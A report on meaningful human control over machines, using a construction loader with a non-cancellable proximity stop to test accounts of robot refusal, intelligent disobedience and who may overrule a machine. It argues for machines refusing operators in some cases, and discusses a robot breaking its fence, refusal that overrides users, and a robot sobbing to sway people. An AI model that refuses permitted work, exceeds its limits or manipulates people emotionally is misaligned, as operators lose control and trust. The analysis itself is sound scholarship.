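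Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and causes the result, but does not weigh any reasons. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement. They argue that a commander who understands a weapon, and sends it only where it will respond to the right reasons, could in principle control it from far away and well in advance. They doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough yet.

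They also apply the account to automated cars, which they think should follow traffic law as society has set it, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of it. If a driver believes red lights don't matter at night and the car stops anyway, the car is still under human control, though not the driver's.

### A loader that will not drive on

A non-cancellable stop can therefore meet the tracking condition. When the loader brakes for a worker, its behavior tracks the designer's reason for the stop, to prevent injury, rather than the operator's reason for moving, to finish the job. The stop also serves the worker's interest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a system to disregard its operator's reasons in some circumstances if it tracks those of designers or legislators well enough.

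However, the loader measures distance, and distance only usually indicates danger:

| Situation | Is somebody within the set distance? | Would moving the loader endanger them? | Does the stop serve the designer's reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker steps in front of the loader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dust blows past the sensor | No | No | No, it only causes delay |
| A worker stands behind a concrete barrier | Yes | No | No, it only causes delay |
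| A worker lies trapped under a wheel | Yes | Less than leaving it there, if it moves the right way | No, it prolongs the injury |

In the barrier and trapped-worker cases, the sensor correctly detects the person, but the loader still does the wrong thing. Distance is a proxy for danger, as snow was for wolves, so a more accurate distance sensor would not help. The trapped-worker case needs a different solution, but a site manager could prevent the barrier case by moving the footpath out of the sensor's range, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot cope with pedestrians.

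Under the tracing condition, much of the responsibility for the stop moves to the designer, who chose the distance that triggers it and decided against a cancel button. If the stop harms somebody, the operator could not have prevented it at that moment. But if an operator parks on a level crossing, knowing that the loader will not move if a pedestrian walks up to it, his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice, like the drunk driver's.

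Operators can answer for such choices only if they know how the machine behaves. Van den Hoven has argued that pilots must check beforehand whether their cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. Boeing made that check impossible for the first 737 MAX crews by leaving MCAS out of their manuals. A loader's manufacturer should tell operators plainly that they cannot cancel the stop, and should explain what to do if the stop leaves somebody trapped.

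### Four design properties

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to reasons" directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore translated the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. They developed the properties through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with an automated car and a hiring program. They did not test the properties on a working system, so these are best used as questions for designers to ask.

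**A moral operating domain.** Manufacturers of automated vehicles already specify the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, such as the types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought to do. For example, a hammer can hit a person as well as a nail, but it should only hit the nail. A loader's moral operating domain might include slopes of up to 10% and exclude driving at people. They suggest enforcing some of these limits as aircraft software stops pilots from exceeding the limits of safe flight, which supports overrides that cannot be cancelled. But moral limits are blurry, and they want humans rather than the AI to decide when the system should depart from them, whereas a stop with no exceptions leaves that decision entirely to the designer.

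People and machines need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. It is dangerous if a driver believes the car is in control while the software operates as if the driver is. If a loader's screen shows only "STOP", the operator does not know what caused it. Showing where the sensor had detected something would at least let the operator know where to look.

**Enough ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which can be written as

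ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

On one theory of human control, nobody should have authority over something they can't control, or be responsible for something they have no authority over. People should have a reasonable way to overrule the AI, but final authority is worth little without the ability to use it. In the quarry example from the section on European law, the remote supervisor sees only gravel where a worker is crouching. Letting her restart the loader would give her more authority than she has the ability to use. If she isn't allowed to restart it, blaming her for the lost time would make her responsible for something outside her authority. Somebody standing beside the loader can see more, so the theory would support giving that person more authority.

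**Links between human decisions and machine actions.** People who make morally important decisions about a system should know they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to those decisions. For a loader, the manufacturer would record who set the stopping distance, which tests it was based on and who decided that operators could not cancel the stop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The requirement is useful here because a stop that operators cannot cancel moves responsibility to people off site who could otherwise be hard to identify.

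### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system track relevant human reasons, without specifying whose. Deciding which reasons are relevant takes a moral judgement. Two people could therefore accept the definition but disagree about whether a loader meets it, because only one of them thinks the driver's knowledge of the site should count.

The definition also permits some bad results. A weapon may be fully under meaningful human control even when a commander knows it cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. In this case, they argue, control at least makes clear whom to prosecute.

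Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account gives bystanders a weaker position than its use in safety debates suggests. They list the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and others along the chain of design and use. A pedestrian who walks past the building site is not on that chain, so her interest in staying alive counts only if somebody on it adopts that interest as a reason. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues improve on this by including everyone with a stake in the system, and they mention pedestrians who never chose to deal with an automated vehicle. But they give no rule for ranking stakeholders when their reasons conflict.

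The word "reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean what motivates somebody, such as a driver's wish to go home early, or what justifies an action, whether or not anyone cares about it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it more easily. For a proximity override, the relevant reasons must be those that justify an action. Otherwise, a loader whose designer, owner and driver were all indifferent to pedestrians could run over a pedestrian and still have tracked every relevant reason.

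When the operator would lose only time, a worker's interest in not being crushed clearly outweighs the operator's. Ranking their interests is much harder when both people are in danger, as when a pedestrian stands in front of a loader that has stopped on a railway line with its driver inside.

### Control exercised in advance

Another objection is that a designer who sets the distance at which a machine reacts to a person, years earlier and in another country, does not control what happens on site. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, meaning justified trust in how the machine will perform. They find both in the US directive on autonomous weapons, which relies mostly on design and testing but sometimes requires a weapon to ask its operator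 for further input.

US diplomats defended indirect control in the treaty talks. They argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. The first point is convincing, and the expected-harm model at the start rests on a similar assumption about operators who have experienced many false stops. But showing that direct control can be poor does not show that control by design is good.

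A designer writes rules for types of situation and never sees the particular worker. A rule that works in the ordinary case may be badly wrong in an unusual one, and if the stop cannot be cancelled, nobody present can correct the mistake. But people often control events by deciding in advance. A parent who locks the medicine cabinet has prevented a poisoning even if she is out when the child tries the door. When a machine has half a second to brake, people can control it only in advance.

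Control by design is therefore real to the extent that the designer can predict the situations and test the machine's response to them. That is realistic in a factory cell with one entrance and a fixed task, but much less so on a city street. Designers can extend their control by collecting and reviewing records of stops and correcting the settings.

### Five tests for accepting a command

Work on refusal begins from the machine's side, with a command that it might carry out or reject. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, presented a mechanism that lets a robot reject a command and explain why. The robot accepts a command only if it passes five tests:

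1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do it?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. **Role and obligation.** Does its social role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it violate a norm?

Briggs and Scheutz ran the mechanism on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In one demonstration, a person told the robot to walk forward on a table, and it refused because it detected no support beyond the edge. When the person promised to catch it, the robot obeyed. The promise gave the robot information that changed the result of the test, but did not cancel the test. Elektor's *Robots Learn How to Say No* covers the same work, in which a Nao may also refuse anyone without the necessary authority.

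An operator's order to drive a loader towards a worker passes the first four tests and fails the fifth. An ordinary proximity override runs only a crude version of the fifth test, which checks whether anybody is within a set distance. The operator can't tell it, for example, that the worker is behind a barrier. Letting operators add such information could reduce unnecessary stops, but the information might be wrong. A mistaken report that a worker has moved away would put the worker's life at risk, which is more serious than the damage the Nao risked if the person who promised to catch it failed.

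In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz argue that robots should be able to refuse instructions mainly because humans are fallible. People give confused instructions, fail to pay attention or deliberately deceive the robot. This fallibility is also a reason to be careful about which of people's explanations a robot accepts.

More recent work also counts refusal as good performance. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes cases where one person's request conflicts with someone else's interests. A robot passes if it names the people affected and proposes a compromise, an order of priority or a refusal, and fails if it carries out the request regardless.

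### Intelligent disobedience

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an unsafe command, which they call intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems working with people need the same ability. She sets out five steps, developed in earlier work with Peter Stone. If a blind handler tells a guide robot to go forward while a car is approaching, the steps would run like this:

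1. **Global objectives.** The robot has a standing goal of keeping the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives.** It interprets the command as a wish to go forward.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers that the handler means to cross the road now.
4. **Consistency check.** It finds that crossing now would put the handler in front of the car.
5. **Mediation.** It stays where it is, asks the handler to wait or proposes another place to cross.

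A robot that infers its handler's plan can object early. In another of Mirsky's examples, the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot use safely. The robot can suggest a different route at once instead of refusing at the kerb, and the handler still reaches the destination.

A loader with a proximity override has the standing goal built in and checks commands against it, but does not infer what the operator wants or plans to do. This makes the stop quick and easy to test, but the loader responds the same way to an operator in a hurry and one trying to rescue somebody. Plan recognition could distinguish the two, but a mistake about the operator's intentions could then release the brakes beside a worker.

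Mirsky recommends starting with teams whose members fully share their goals, such as a guide robot and its handler, and defining clearly where the AI may act alone. She says human designers should keep "ultimate control" over its actions. She also warns that people could exploit a capacity for disobedience to make a system override its own safeguards. The assumption of fully shared goals does not fit a building site well, because the driver may want to finish sooner while the worker wants to stay out of the machine's reach.

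Her scale of disobedience also includes acts beyond refusal. At a high level of autonomy, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That could save the people inside but endanger those outside, who have relied on the fence. The EU's Machinery Regulation would require a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined space. A designer can let a machine refuse a dangerous command without also letting it set aside its own safety limits, and there is good reason to withhold that second power when bystanders are near.

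### Who may overrule a refusal

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, address the question that matters most for a cancel button, which is who has the last word after a machine refuses. Their answer depends on the reason for the refusal:

| The machine refuses because the task | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| is impossible | No |
| would endanger the user | Yes |
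| would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| would be inefficient | In an emergency |

Consent is the basis for distinguishing the user from other people, and for this report's opening argument against a cancel button. The machine must justify each refusal, and a user who overrules it must have the authority to do so and accept liability.

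This short position paper is not fully consistent. Slavkovik and colleagues treat a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car as a case where the human should have no choice. But the danger is to the owner, who could therefore overrule the refusal according to their table. Users should have to know what the danger to them is before they can overrule a refusal, and this condition would resolve the inconsistency. The owner cannot see the car, so he has not accepted the risk in any real sense, and the robot may not have time to explain it.

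The row on ethics and law is harder to defend. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other private data. The table lets the user overrule this refusal by accepting liability, although the victims, like a worker behind a loader, have not consented. Scheutz takes the opposite view in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say no*, writing that robots should in general never perform illegal actions. His rule would protect the victims, but it would also stop a taxi from making an illegal U-turn on an empty street to get a dying passenger to hospital. In both cases, asking who might be harmed works better than asking whether the action is legal.

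Accepting liability does little to protect a bystander, because liability determines who pays after an injury, and a driver who is sure that nobody is there will accept it readily.

### The case for always allowing an override

Jalaeian and colleagues defend the opposite rule, that "systems must always allow for user override". The rule is part of one of their 14 design heuristics, which they drew from a review of 120 articles and revised after eight practitioners, and then 13 more, commented on how useful and clear the heuristics were. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical testing, so nobody has shown that machines built to this rule injure fewer people.

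They also rank how forcefully a technology can intervene. The most assertive form is a takeover, in which the machine acts without the user's input, as when a robot backs away from somebody. Next comes a hard stop, which blocks work until some condition is met. A proximity stop that the user cannot cancel is a hard stop in this sense. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use assertive interventions sparingly, because misleading ones can make people perform much worse.

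Jalaeian and colleagues mainly argue that users must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control. This argument rests on the same principle as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. A company can satisfy that rule by giving the operator more authority or by holding the operator responsible for less. Jalaeian and colleagues consider only the first option because they assume that the user's responsibility is fixed. The tracing condition makes the second possible by moving responsibility to a designer who understands the machine and accepts blame for it.

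The argument is therefore strong against companies that take away the operator's control and still blame the operator, but weak against a manufacturer that accepts responsibility for the stop. It also leaves out the bystander, whose safety does not depend on whether the operator's authority matches their responsibility.

### A worker pinned under a loader

Suppose a worker slips behind a reversing loader. The loader detects him and brakes, but a rear wheel rolls onto his leg before it stops. The driver climbs down and sees that moving the loader half a metre forward would free him. She gets back in and selects forward, but the loader does not move because it still detects a person within the set distance.

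If users can always override, she cancels the stop and drives off his leg, and the rule needs no special provision for this case. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, the answer depends on how the loader classifies the movement. If it could recognize that staying put was the greater danger, it would have no reason to refuse. If it measured only distance, it would classify any movement as a danger to somebody else, and the driver could not overrule it. Briggs and Scheutz's permissibility test has the same weakness if the norm is "never move near a person" instead of "do not injure anyone". A loader following Mirsky's steps could help if it recognized the rescue, but nobody should rely on software to recognize such a rare event.

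The table bars the operator from overruling a safety override that protects other people, because bystanders cannot consent. That reason does not apply here. The man under the wheel can shout at her to move, and if he is unconscious, she can reasonably assume that he would want her to.

The table therefore needs an exception for rescue, which should be narrow because moving the loader could also make the injury worse. The driver cannot see the wheel from the cab, and if she selects the wrong direction she will drive further onto the trapped person. A hold-down button beside the loader, like the one suggested in the section on European law, would be safer because the rescuer could see the trapped person while using it. At 5 cm per second, the loader would take ten seconds to move half a metre. If it started in the wrong direction and the rescuer let go after half a second, it would have moved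 2.5 cm, plus a short braking distance. The instructions also need to cover cases where the crew should lift the loader with a jack instead of driving it.

A crew might misuse the rescue control to get past inconvenient stops. This would be tedious, because someone would have to climb down and hold a button while the loader crawled. Each use would also be recorded, so managers could see the misuse.

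The rule that users can always override the machine fails in the ordinary case, when the driver thinks a stop is false but a worker is standing unseen behind the loader. The rule would need an exception for people who have not consented to the risk. But a proximity override exists to protect those people, so the exception would cover nearly every genuine stop and leave little of the rule. The rescue exception, by contrast, applies only in rare emergencies. For machines among bystanders, the table with an added way to free somebody is therefore a better starting point than a general right to override.

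### How people react when a robot refuses

Even a justified refusal may fail if people resent it or find a way around it. In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in Scientific American, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of cans, including one it appeared to have just built. In one group, the robot obeyed without complaint, and every participant had it destroy its own tower. In the other, it protested and finally sobbed, and 12 of 23 participants left the tower standing.

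With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The result suggests that a machine can influence people by objecting, even when it would obey if they insisted. That is useful if the objection is right. But these participants gave way over a pile of cans, so an emotional protest might also discourage a driver from making a necessary movement.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the wording of a refusal should threaten the listener's self-image only in proportion to how serious the violation is. A sharp rebuke suits an order to hurt somebody but not a minor breach of etiquette. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) cites their experiment as showing that people like a robot less when its politeness does not match the offence. A driver may dislike a loader's alarm and still wait, but drivers who find the machine unreasonable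 have one more motive to defeat the sensor.

Explanations may reduce that resentment if they come at the right time. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more, and performed better, when they could ask for information as needed than when it arrived in a fixed sequence. A loader could show "person detected, rear left" at once and let the operator open the camera image and sensor readings with one touch.

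*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* deals with robots that ask what a person meant by an ambiguous command. If one interpretation is immoral, asking about it can imply that the robot would be willing to do it, and earlier experiments suggest that this can weaken people's moral norms. Participants in the paper's experiment rated the robot as more intelligent when it used a method designed to avoid that implication. A loader that stops for a worker and displays "Continue?" has a similar problem, because the question implies that driving on is acceptable.
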